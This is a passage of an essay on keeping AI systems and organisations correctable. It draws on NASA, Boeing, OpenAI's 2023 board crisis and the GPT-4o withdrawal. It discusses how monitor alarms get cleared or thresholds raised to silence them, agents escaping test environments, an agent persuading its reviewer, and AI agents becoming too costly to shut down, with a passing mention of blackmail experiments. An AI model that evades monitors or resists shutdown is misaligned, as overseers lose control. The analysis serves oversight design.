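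The Navy gave its safety office independent status in 1985, but this did not protect the programme from complacency. Sullivan said that a mid-1980s review, which the *Challenger* disaster made more urgent, found staff starting to treat standards as goals rather than requirements, partly because of past success. Staff now have annual training that includes a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

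Harold Gehman, who led the inquiry into the loss of a second shuttle, *Columbia*, wanted NASA to learn from such models. SpaceNews quotes his 2003 warning that cost and schedule pressures would return within a year or so. He wanted a process for raising and settling safety issues without relying on senior managers to step in.

### Warnings inside AI companies

OpenAI has a body with a similar purpose, the Deployment Safety Board, which reviews models before release. In 2025, Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* on a dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, needed the board's approval. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers had said it didn't need approval. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who did not confirm this. In 2026, witnesses testified under oath about the safety board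 and GPT-4 Turbo.

Lying under oath is a crime, but sworn testimony can still rest on what the witness heard from somebody else. Altman may have misunderstood the lawyers' advice. The dispute also doesn't show that a review would have found anything wrong with the model. But if one executive's account of legal advice could be enough to bypass the board, the board had less power to refuse than a SUBSAFE authority has.

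OpenAI has also closed two teams that worked on long-term safety. Its Superalignment team studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. In 2023 OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the work into its wider research. That October it closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for more capable AI.

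Neither team had the power to stop a release, so closing the teams did not remove a veto. Spreading safety staff across a company might counter the problem Pernell describes, since no department could assume that safety was another department's job. But researchers who report to the head of a product are in much the same position as Thiokol's engineers.

In November 2026, Axios reported in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies' most capable internal models could be released safely. Those models had been hard to control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make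 it safe.

The companies had not overruled these warnings when Axios published its report. The staff may be wrong, and their doubts do not measure the risk. But the companies can justify a delay without proof of danger if the risk outweighs the drawbacks of waiting.

AI developers work under conditions like those behind the *Challenger* decision. Every delay costs them money, and many of their failures end without disaster. An agent that escapes a test environment and does little damage resembles a booster that comes back with a scorched O-ring. Each such escape may make the next one seem more acceptable.

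### What should happen when a monitor raises an alarm

When an automated monitor flags an AI agent's behaviour, the developer can let the agent continue until somebody stops it, or pause it until somebody allows it to continue. Credit Suisse in effect took the first approach, so every postponed decision favoured Archegos. If an alarm pauses the work, the people who want to continue have to justify it.

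Pausing is easier to justify when little is lost by it. If the developer can hold back one action at a loss of 0.1, instead of stopping a whole system at a loss of 10, and the possible harm is still 1,000, the probability of harm needed to justify a pause falls from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent. The developer can then sensibly act on much weaker warnings. An agent also needs a safe place to stop, since halting it halfway through moving a hospital's records could itself do harm.

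A pause does not help if the wrong person can end it. NASA had a safe default, because Hardy would not launch against Thiokol's advice. The default failed when Thiokol's managers, who had an interest in pleasing NASA as their customer, withdrew that advice. As in the Navy, the person who clears an alarm should understand the system and have no responsibility for its release date. She should also rely on evidence that does not come from the AI agent, which may be able to persuade her to make a mistake.

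The same person should have to approve any change to the monitor. Otherwise a product team that cannot clear an alarm can raise the threshold until the alarm stops, much as Credit Suisse switched to "Bad Week". To keep standards from slipping gradually, as NASA's did, the developer can compare each exception with the original standard instead of the last exception, give it an expiry date and report it to somebody senior.

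False alarms make all this harder. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A sensitive monitor flags 9 of the harmful ones and 1 per cent of the rest, or about 100, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. If each harmful action that gets through does 100 times as much damage as a pause, the monitor is still well worth having.

| | Sensitive monitor | Quieter monitor |
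|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| False alarms | 100 | 10 |
| Cost of pauses | 1,090 | 170 |
| Cost of harmful actions missed | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Total with attentive reviewers | 2,090 | 3,170 |

The sensitive monitor is better as long as its reviewers pay attention. But people who see eleven false alarms for every real one may start clearing alarms without looking. There are nine real alarms, and each one they wrongly clear adds 1,000 to the cost. If they clear more than 12 per cent of the real alarms, the quieter monitor does better, assuming its reviewers stay attentive. A developer can measure that share by putting known harmful actions in the reviewers' queue and counting how many they clear.

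## Removals that staff, investors or users reverse

An overseer who heeds a warning and orders a stop still needs other people to comply. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, and by the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back. Most of the people involved have since testified under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival company. Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in spring 2026.

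### The board's legal powers

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later created for-profit companies to raise money, which the nonprofit's board controlled. The board could dismiss the chief executive. Godoy (2023), in *Few ways to force OpenAI governance changes*, explained during the crisis that only directors could elect or remove directors. Investors could not remove them, even Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars. Outside the board, only a judge or a state attorney general could force directors out.

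The board had six members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and the policy researcher Helen Toner. They owned no shares in OpenAI, so they would not lose money if its value fell. Removing Altman required a majority of four votes, so Sutskever and all three independent directors had to agree.

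### A case prepared in secret

The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* gives Sutskever's account, as he told it to lawyers in October 2025. He had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but it did not seem feasible until several directors had left and most of the rest were no longer obviously friendly with Altman. After he discussed his concerns with the three independent directors, one of them, probably D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. Sutskever sent the three directors a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of consistently lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman.

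He sent the memo in a form that would disappear because he feared it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

Secrecy made the evidence harder to check. Most or all of the screenshots came from one person, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The memo said that Altman had lost an earlier job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. He also did not speak to several other people the memo named, and he testified that it hadn't occurred to him to do so. He said he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge is in such matters.

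An overseer who expects an agent to resist removal has a good reason to hide her plans. But secrecy makes it harder to confirm the evidence or prepare to carry on without the agent, because the people who could help are often people who might warn the agent. A corrigible agent has the further advantage that its overseer can investigate openly, and can even ask the agent for its account.

### Five days in November

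The four directors signed Altman's dismissal on 16 November. OpenAI (2023) announced it the next day, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had hindered its work. Murati would take over temporarily, and the board expected a seamless transition. Brockman was to lose his board seat but stay as president. He resigned within hours. According to Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Microsoft heard about the dismissal a minute before the public did.

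McCauley testified that the directors heard reports over the weekend that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup". The directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea, which soon failed. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video service Twitch.

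*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 text messages that Altman and Murati exchanged that night. Altman offered to walk away if it would help. He also said that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had turned down an arrangement D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to accept. Murati told him that the directors didn't care if everyone quit.

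On Monday Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. OpenAI's employees then began signing a letter calling on the directors to reinstate both men and resign. If the directors refused, the signatories might leave for Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reported more than 500 signatures out of about 770 employees, and South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* later reported more than 700. Murati's name was first on the letter. Sutskever also signed, and told the court in 2026 that he had done so to try to save the company from destruction.

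Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, became directors. Altman had no seat at first but regained one in March 2024. According to California Insider, his conditions for returning had included removing the old board and a chance to vet the new one, with Nadella's approval, so he had a say in who would oversee him after his dismissal.

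### Disputed motives

Toner testified that the directors had no single reason for dismissing Altman. She described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. One of her examples, reported by Daily Journal, was that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media. McCauley said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them, at a time when she expected AI safety to matter much more, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

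Altman testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the misunderstandings. Murati's evidence partly supports each side. In Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she said he told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive. But she also described her concerns as entirely about management.

The new board set up a committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the old board's public statement had given its reasons accurately. It found that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their powers,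 but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. They had moved quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning key stakeholders and without giving him a chance to respond.

This summary comes from an interested party, since the committee belonged to the board that the reinstatement had created. OpenAI did not release the full report, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. Still, Sutskever's testimony agrees with the summary about the process, which he said was rushed because the directors were inexperienced. Sutskever also had an interest, since he still had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. But his criticism of the process reflected badly on him as well as on the other directors, which makes it more believable.

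The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because none of them attributes Altman's dismissal to a dangerous product. They differ over whether he deliberately misled the directors and whether he had done enough to justify removing him. If Toner and McCauley are right, the board dismissed him because it could no longer oversee him, and he had broken the human equivalent of Soares and colleagues' condition that an AI not deceive its overseers. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* defends the directors on similar grounds. If they were losing the ability to tell whether Altman was serving the nonprofit's purposes, acting on that concern was part of their legal duty.

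This is a respectable reason for dismissal, but it is hard to explain to employees. The directors could not point to an accident or missing money, and their evidence was many small episodes that colleagues had described in confidence.

### Why legal power was not enough

The directors could legally have stayed, and three of the four had not changed sides. They gave way because the company they controlled might soon have lost almost all its staff. The researcher Noam Brown wrote in a post, "There will be no OpenAI left to govern" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

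Many employees owned shares and were about to sell some of them to outside investors. Fortune (2023) called that sale "as good as dead" without Altman, because the buyers had not yet sent the money. It also noted that employees stood to lose a lot by following him to Microsoft. Their shares therefore gave them a reason to want Altman back at OpenAI rather than to leave.

The OpenAI employees' threat to leave was believable because Microsoft had offered to hire all of them, under the same leader. Several hundred people rarely resign together, because each has to find another job and most would lose touch with their colleagues. Microsoft also supplied the computers that OpenAI ran on.

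The board's silence about its reasons probably helped to unite the staff, who complained in their letter that the directors had never clearly said why they dismissed Altman. Murati could have told her colleagues that her own complaints had contributed to the decision. Toner testified that Murati had no interest in doing so, and would not stay on as interim chief executive unless the board made its decision look legitimate. Toner thought Murati was the person best placed to make it look legitimate. She said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that her own choice would shape the outcome.

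No one can know whether a fuller explanation would have changed many minds, but the directors do not seem to have thought they would need one. WilmerHale found that they expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever had expected the employees not to feel strongly either way.

### Superstakeholders

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that OpenAI had protected its board against the wrong people. It starts from the work of the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales on *amoral drift*, the tendency of companies with social aims to abandon them for profit. Hart and Zingales attribute this drift to pressure from shareholders. If a bidder offers a high price for a company and plans to make it more profitable and more harmful, each small shareholder may sell, because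 one person's decision will hardly affect the outcome. Boards that want to keep control therefore pursue profit before a bidder can appear.

OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to shield their boards from this kind of pressure. But they had too little cash for the skilled researchers and huge amounts of computing power they needed, so they paid partly in shares or claims on future profits. According to the chapter, this created *superstakeholders*, who have a large stake in profits and also supply something the company cannot do without. An ordinary shareholder who disagrees with the board can vote or sell, but a researcher can stop working and a computing supplier can turn off the machines. In 2023 Altman said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off.

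Paying people in shares also changes how much risk they want the company to take. An employee with only a salary may lose her job if a risky plan fails and gets nothing extra if it succeeds, so she tends to prefer caution, whereas an employee with shares may become rich if it succeeds. OpenAI's staff finally sold their shares in February 2024 at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

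The chapter presents its account of what happened inside OpenAI as speculation. Employees with valuable shares may also have been loyal to Altman, or angry with directors who would not explain themselves. Sutskever owned shares and testified that he was not worried about losing them. Checking whether employees with few shares were less likely to sign the letter would reveal little, because more than nine in ten employees signed and there is little variation to explain.

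The chapter suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets its safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. But someone would have to measure safety, and a board that had already drifted towards profit could not be trusted to do it. Some dangers might also appear only years after employees received their shares. Another option is to pay people in cash, which the company could raise with loans that turn into shares if it abandons its mission. Existing shareholders would then lose from any drift. But it would be hard to find enough lenders who will accept a low return.

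Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. Such a committee might have produced a better investigation than Sutskever's memo. But OpenAI's board already had the legal power to remove Altman, and another committee would not have made OpenAI's staff easier to replace.

### How a threat to leave changes the decision

Suppose the board values removing the chief executive at 20 and losing most of the staff at −100. If the probability of a mass departure is *q*, the expected value of holding firm is 20 − 100*q*. If giving way is worth 0, the board should hold firm only while it thinks a mass departure is less than 20 per cent likely.

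Each signature on a letter raises the board's estimate of the chance that staff really mean to leave. Suppose the board starts at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. A letter with 500 signatures might be three times as likely to appear if the staff mean to leave as if they are bluffing, which would raise the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. If a letter with 700 signatures is six times as likely, the odds rise to 6 to 9 instead, or 40 per cent.

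| What the board has seen | Estimated chance of mass departure | Value of holding firm |
|---|---|---|
| No letter | 10% | 10 |
| 500 signatures | 25% | −5 |
| 700 signatures | 40% | −20 |

The board gives way even though it still thinks the staff will probably stay, so a threat can succeed without anyone finding out whether it was a bluff. OpenAI's employees wrote only that they might resign, and signing a letter with hundreds of colleagues is much easier than leaving a job.

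Each signature can also make other employees more likely to leave, because it suggests that more of their colleagues will go. An employee who resigns alone gives up shares that will keep their value. But if she expects almost everyone to go, the shares will be worth little even if she stays, so she may as well take the job at Microsoft.

The result depends on how much the board thinks it would lose. During the crisis, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. In the model, her answer values the loss of the company at much less than 100. If the figure were 25, the board would hold firm until it thought a departure was 80 per cent likely. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances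 in which she would be right, but that these were not among them.

Toner's argument also needs adjusting for where the staff would have gone. If they had followed Altman to Microsoft, they could have continued the same work for a company without a nonprofit board. The board would then have lost both its staff and the benefit of removing him, so holding firm would be worth 20(1 − *q*) − 100*q*. This lowers the threshold to about 17 per cent.

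A board also loses something by giving way. Reversing a dismissal under pressure will make the next one harder, and OpenAI's directors had to give up their seats. If the board values this loss at 15, it should hold firm up to 35 per cent. Fan and Nguyen think the reversal weakened oversight at OpenAI because it showed that business pressure could override the board.

A board can do most to lower *q* before it announces the removal. It can find a successor who will defend the decision in public, prepare an explanation that staff will accept, and make sure its main supplier will not hire all the staff. OpenAI's board did not do these things, and its secrecy made each harder.

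### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 users got OpenAI to reverse its removal of an AI model. On 7 August the company released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, its main model for over a year, from ChatGPT. Users protested at once. Some had built their work around the old model, and others wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day Altman said paying customers would get it back, and he later said it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on.

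There is no evidence that GPT-4o planned this, which makes the case quite different from the blackmail experiments. Its users organised the protest themselves, and the model had no access to OpenAI's plan to withdraw it. The users' dependence on the model was enough by itself to reverse the shutdown. A perfectly corrigible model could become just as hard to remove if enough people came to rely on it.

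Training may still have contributed. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and the company partly blamed its use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. A developer that rewards a model for pleasing people may unintentionally produce one that people are unwilling to lose. The managers Shleifer and Vishny describe got a similar advantage from their customers' personal trust.

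OpenAI successfully withdrew the flattering update, starting within days. Few users had reason to object, because they went back to the previous version of the same model. In August they got a model that was better at many tasks, but people who had grown attached to GPT-4o did not see it as a replacement.

The August case is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would have given way if it had thought GPT-4o was dangerous. OpenAI had withdrawn the model mainly to simplify its product, so it lost little by restoring it. In the departure model, removal was worth far less than 20.

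OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Some users protested, but this time the company did not reverse its decision. It said only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing the model each day. Waiting had made removal easier because most people had moved to newer models, but a developer that finds a serious fault in a model cannot wait six months for users to switch.

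### Organisations that run on AI agents

OpenAI's directors could hope that their employees were bluffing, but a company that switches off the AI agents doing its work loses that workforce immediately, so *q* is 1. If the shutdown is worth 20 and the lost work is worth 100, the company will leave the agents running, even without a threat, unless it has another way to get the work done. Kolt had this problem in mind when he doubted that principals could rely on termination to control AI agents.

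The company can lower the cost of a shutdown with *fallback capacity*, such as people who still know how to do the work, simpler software or a different AI system. With these figures, a shutdown is worthwhile only if the fallback covers more than 80 per cent of the work. The company could also shorten the interruption. If it loses 5 for each day without its agents and needs 20 days to bring a corrected version into service, the shutdown costs 100. If it needs only 3 days, the shutdown costs 15 and is worthwhile even without a fallback.

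Companies can easily overestimate how much work their fallback will cover when they shut down their AI agents. If managers expect it to cover 90 per cent, they will plan for 10 per cent of the work to go undone. If it covers only 70 per cent, three times as much will go undone, and they will find out during the shutdown, when customers are complaining and the quickest remedy is to turn the agents back on. OpenAI's board made much the same mistake when it expected a seamless transition.

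A rehearsal would reveal the true figure while the company could safely stop the exercise. Netflix has long done something similar with a program called Chaos Monkey, which switches off some of its servers at random during working hours so that engineers have to build services that survive the loss. A rehearsal with AI agents would need to go further and stop every agent that shares a model, because a fault in the model would affect them all at once. It would also have to last long enough to expose tasks that people do only once a month.

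Shutdowns still cause some pain even when they are rehearsed. Keeping employees in practice costs money, and a company that never expects to need their skills will be tempted to cut the expense, as its competitors may already have done. Employees who once did the work by hand also leave or forget how, so stopping can become harder each year without anyone intending it.

Much depends on who bears that loss. Suppose a developer discovers a fault in agents that schedule operations at many hospitals. Stopping them might mean a loss of 10 for the developer in fees, 60 for the hospitals in extra work and 30 for the patients in delays. If the developer counted only its own loss, it would stop the agents too readily. But the hospitals can threaten to switch suppliers, and the developer may then leave the agents running even when stopping them would be better overall. The people a faulty agent might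 harm often have no such leverage. At OpenAI, too, the groups that expected to lose from the dismissal could organise within days, while the public that the board was supposed to serve played no part.

A compensation fund or an insurance contract could give customers less reason to resist a justified stop by paying them for it. The developer would need to show somebody independent that the stop was justified, or customers would pay for the developer's mistakes.

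After the US government's order of June 2026, customers went without full access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nineteen days, much longer than GPT-4o's first absence. Customers could complain to Anthropic, but Anthropic could not lift the order, and the Commerce Department did not depend on their business. Meanwhile, they could use other companies' models. This is only one case, and it concerned who was allowed to use the models rather than anything the models had done.

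The order also exposed a weakness in some fallback plans. A customer that had planned to use Mythos 5 whenever Fable 5 was unavailable would have lost both on the same day. Two models from one developer can also fail together for technical reasons, since they may have learned the same fault from similar training. A model from a different developer is a safer fallback, and people who have recently done the work are safer still.

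## Removal powers that founders escape or organisations let lapse

OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss Sam Altman but could not make the dismissal last. At some companies the directors are even weaker, because the founder controls the votes that appoint them. Other organisations start with working safeguards and let them lapse.

### Shares with extra votes

Most listed companies give every share one vote. A *dual-class* company sells ordinary shares to the public, while its founders keep shares with extra votes, often ten each. Suppose a founder owns 10 shares with ten votes each, and outside investors own 90 with one vote each. She has 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53 per cent, but owns only 10 per cent of the company. If she makes a decision that lowers the company's value, the investors bear 90 per cent of the loss, but they can't outvote her.

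A founder can also sell shares without giving up much control. If she holds 20 ten-vote shares and 10 ordinary ones in a company with 100 shares, selling the ordinary ones loses her only 10 of her 210 votes.

| | Share of the company | Share of the votes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | 30% | 75% | 45 points |
| After the sale | 20% | 71% | 51 points |

The founder has sold a third of her stake, but her share of the votes has fallen by less than four percentage points. Economists call the difference between a shareholder's share of the votes and share of the equity the *wedge*.

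Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive and chairman of Meta, owns roughly 13 per cent of the company and has about 60 per cent of the votes. Meta's directors could legally dismiss him, but he could then replace them. In 2019 outside shareholders cast most of their votes for an independent chairman, but the proposal failed. Roddel (2018) lists Facebook, now Meta, with Google, Comcast and Berkshire Hathaway as large companies whose controlling shareholders have most of the votes but a minority of the equity. Such a founder doesn't need to make himself costly to replace, as Shleifer and Vishny's railway executive did, because nobody else can start the process of replacing him.

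### How founder control ages

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, argue against letting founders keep control for ever through shares with extra votes. These votes may benefit a young company by protecting a talented founder from impatient investors. As the company matures, her original vision matters less. She also tends to own less of the company, so she bears less of the loss if she runs it for her own benefit.

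A founder who owns less of the company also has less reason to give up her extra votes. Suppose a switch to one vote per share would raise the company's value by 100, and control is worth 15 to her. With a 30 per cent stake she would gain 30 and agree to the switch, but with a 10 per cent stake she would gain only 10 and refuse, even though the other shareholders would gain 90.

The evidence mostly fits this argument. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) compared 563 American dual-class companies with similar companies that had one vote per share. Around the time they went public, the dual-class companies had an average Tobin's Q (roughly, market value divided by the value of assets) of 3.20, against 2.81 for the others, a premium of 14 per cent. The premium then faded, and after seven to nine years the dual-class companies had lower valuations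 than their counterparts. Valuations fell especially sharply at companies where the gap between insiders' voting power and their share of ownership had grown. Only about a fifth of dual-class companies gave up their extra votes within ten years.

Extra votes may not have caused this pattern. Founders can insist on extra votes when investors are especially keen on their company, and that enthusiasm may fade whatever the voting rules are. Cremers and colleagues accept that most of their results fit this explanation too. Market value also measures only what a company is worth to its investors, so a founder could make them rich while doing harm to other people that nobody had the power to stop.

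Bebchuk and Kastiel suggest that a founder's extra votes should expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders with no ties to the founder vote to extend them. The findings of Cremers and colleagues would support holding that vote after about seven years. Investors have the best chance of getting such a limit before the company goes public, while the founder still needs their money.

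### Founders who left despite their votes

In 2017 Travis Kalanick was chief executive of Uber, the ride-hailing company he had co-founded. He and his allies held most of the votes, and he had the right to fill three seats on the board. That June, after months of scandal, including complaints of sexual harassment at the company, five large investors demanded his resignation. Together they held about 40 per cent of the votes, too few to force him out. He resigned within hours but kept a seat on the board.

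Uber had lost about $2.8 billion the year before and needed to keep raising money. New investors were unlikely to buy into a public fight between the founder and his largest backers. Kalanick may also have had personal reasons to go, since his mother had died in a boating accident a few weeks earlier. The link with money is clearer in Uber's later agreement to abolish its extra votes, which was part of a deal that made the Japanese company SoftBank a major shareholder.

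Adam Neumann had even stronger rights at WeWork, a shared-office company. When it published its plans to go public in August 2019, his shares carried 20 votes each and he could have dismissed the board. WeWork had lost nearly $2 billion in 2018 and was counting on raising at least $3 billion from selling shares, plus a $6 billion loan that depended on the sale. Investors disliked the losses, Neumann's control and his private dealings with the company. Its expected value fell from $47 billion to less than $20 billion, and WeWork postponed the sale. In September Neumann voted with the other directors for his own departure as chief executive, and he cut his votes to three per share. SoftBank rescued the company the following month and offered him a generous exit package, part of which it later refused to pay.

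A founder might agree to leave if the company needs money that investors won't provide while he stays. As an invented example, suppose he owns 20 per cent of the company and control is worth 3 to him. If he stays, investors provide no more money and the company is worth 10, so his position is worth 2 + 3 = 5. If he leaves, they invest, the company is worth 40 and his stake is worth 8, so he does better by leaving. But if the company could fund itself and would be worth 38 under him, staying would be worth 7.6 + 3 = 10.6 and he would keep his job.

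Meta has had little need for outside money for most of its life, because advertising brings in tens of billions of dollars a year. It has begun to borrow heavily to build data centres, which could give its lenders some influence. But lenders have little reason to care who runs the company as long as they are repaid.

Both removals succeeded because the people behind them controlled something the company could not do without. The same kind of dependence saved Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, when the staff and Microsoft took his side. Dependence therefore gives power to whoever supplies the money, labour or computers, and they may use it for or against the overseer. That power also lasts only as long as the need does. WeWork's investors had earlier put in billions of dollars without insisting on any limit to Neumann's votes. An AI system that runs on computers somebody else pays for is in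 a position like Uber's, whatever formal permissions it has collected.

### What happened to NASA's reforms

In February 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and struck the wing 82 seconds after launch. Foam had come off on earlier flights, and NASA had grown used to it, much as it had grown used to damaged O-rings before the loss of *Challenger*. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) concluded that the causes of the *Challenger* failure "have not been fixed". NASA had made many of the changes the *Challenger* commission recommended, but by 2003 schedule pressure, a silent safety programme and a lack of concern about unexpected damage had returned.

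The *Challenger* commission wanted a safety office with direct authority across NASA. NASA created the office, but the reform was incomplete from the start because each space centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director.

Other reforms gave way to cost-cutting. In the decade before the accident, the shuttle programme's budget lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power. Its workforce fell from about 30,000 in 1993 to 17,500 in 2002, and the number of NASA employees in it fell by more than half. NASA handed more of the work, including some safety oversight, to contractors. Daniel Goldin, who ran the agency for most of this period, favoured a management theory that considered internal checks unnecessary because the people doing the work should take responsibility for its quality. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that management decisions had gradually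 undone the reforms, and it held the White House and Congress partly responsible for the constraints on NASA.

A safety measure can also hide a problem. After *Challenger*, NASA began using the label "in-family" for faults its engineers had seen before, so that unfamiliar faults would get more attention. Foam strikes were common enough to get this label, so they received less attention. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. Managers gave the event a lower status than they had given similar ones, then postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after *Columbia*'s flight.

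Success made the decline harder to see. In September 2001 a senior NASA official told Congress that the agency had reduced the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five. By the time *Columbia* took off, 87 missions in a row had ended safely. A run that long would happen 42 per cent of the time if the chance of losing a shuttle were 1 in 100 per flight, and 84 per cent of the time if it were 1 in 500. The record was only twice as likely under the lower risk, so it was weak evidence that the shuttle had become five times safer.

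NASA still stopped launches, sometimes for months, when engineers found wiring faults or cracked parts that could clearly destroy a shuttle. Its safeguards failed for a problem that managers had already classed as routine. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected the next reforms to fade as well, warning that the energy that follows an accident "will inevitably dissipate over time". It therefore asked for changes to NASA's organisation that would not depend on people remembering *Columbia*.

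### Boeing's door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 at about 14,800 feet. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. Eight people had minor injuries and the aircraft landed safely. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025), the official accident report, found that four bolts had been missing since the aircraft left the factory. Workers had opened the plug in September 2023 to repair nearby rivets, but nobody created the required record of the removal. The record would have led to an inspection after the plug was closed, and without it no inspection took place.

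Boeing had known for at least ten years that its staff had trouble with the instruction for removing parts. It revised the instruction 11 times between 2013 and 2023. Each time Boeing found that people were not following the instruction, it tried to clarify it or add to it. The document grew to more than 50 pages and listed more cases where a record was unnecessary than cases where one was required. The FAA accepted Boeing's corrections, but the problems continued.

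Boeing was also losing the people who could have managed without clear instructions. A Boeing executive said the share of the 737 programme's employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from about half to between 25 and 30 per cent. One reason was the correction that followed two 737 MAX crashes, when the FAA grounded the aircraft, Boeing cut production and many workers left. The pandemic made the losses worse. When Boeing raised production again in 2022, it hired many people who had never worked in manufacturing, without assessing the risk. They learned on the job, but workers seldom needed to open a door plug. The team member who usually did it was on leave on the day in question.

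The FAA's records made the pattern hard to see. The agency usually destroyed records of violations five years after closing a case. In the year before workers opened the plug, its inspectors recorded 68 possible violations at the factory, and none mentioned the instruction for removing parts. An inspector planning the next year's audits could easily have treated a ten-year-old problem as a series of unrelated mistakes.

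Boeing had also agreed with the FAA in 2015 to set up a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks across the company. The system began operating in 2021 but had not fully reached the 737 production line by the time of the accident. NTSB investigators interviewed fifteen production workers and managers, and none of them could explain what the system was.

A panel of experts that Congress had ordered after the MAX crashes reached similar conclusions a month after the blowout. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* describes safety procedures that confused employees because they were complicated and kept changing. Boeing had reorganised the management of the staff who checked its aircraft on the FAA's behalf, which gave managers fewer opportunities to punish them for raising concerns. But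 managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and whom to lay off first.

The door plug blowout is a less direct relapse than *Columbia*. The MAX crashes came from a flawed design and its certification, whereas the blowout came from a factory mistake. The trouble with the instruction also began before either crash. Investigators could not judge whether Boeing's safety culture or pressure on workers had contributed, because a long strike kept them from surveying staff. Still, corrections faded at both organisations, at NASA because it cut back the people and offices that made its reforms work, and at Boeing because it kept adding to the instruction until workers could no longer use it.

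### Repair and successors

Soares and colleagues require a corrigible agent to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report that they are broken. Between January 2019 and April 2024, Boeing employees filed 35 internal reports about problems with the instruction for removing parts. Boeing responded with revisions, alerts and training, but the instruction still didn't work. Reporting a fault is therefore not enough unless somebody later checks that the repair worked. An AI system could meet the requirement by reporting a broken shutdown button and still run for years without a working one.

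They also require an agent to preserve its overseers' control as it modifies itself or creates other systems. NASA failed to meet a human version of this requirement. The shuttle's safety oversight weakened each time the agency reorganised, cut its budget or moved work to contractors, though nobody decided to abolish it.

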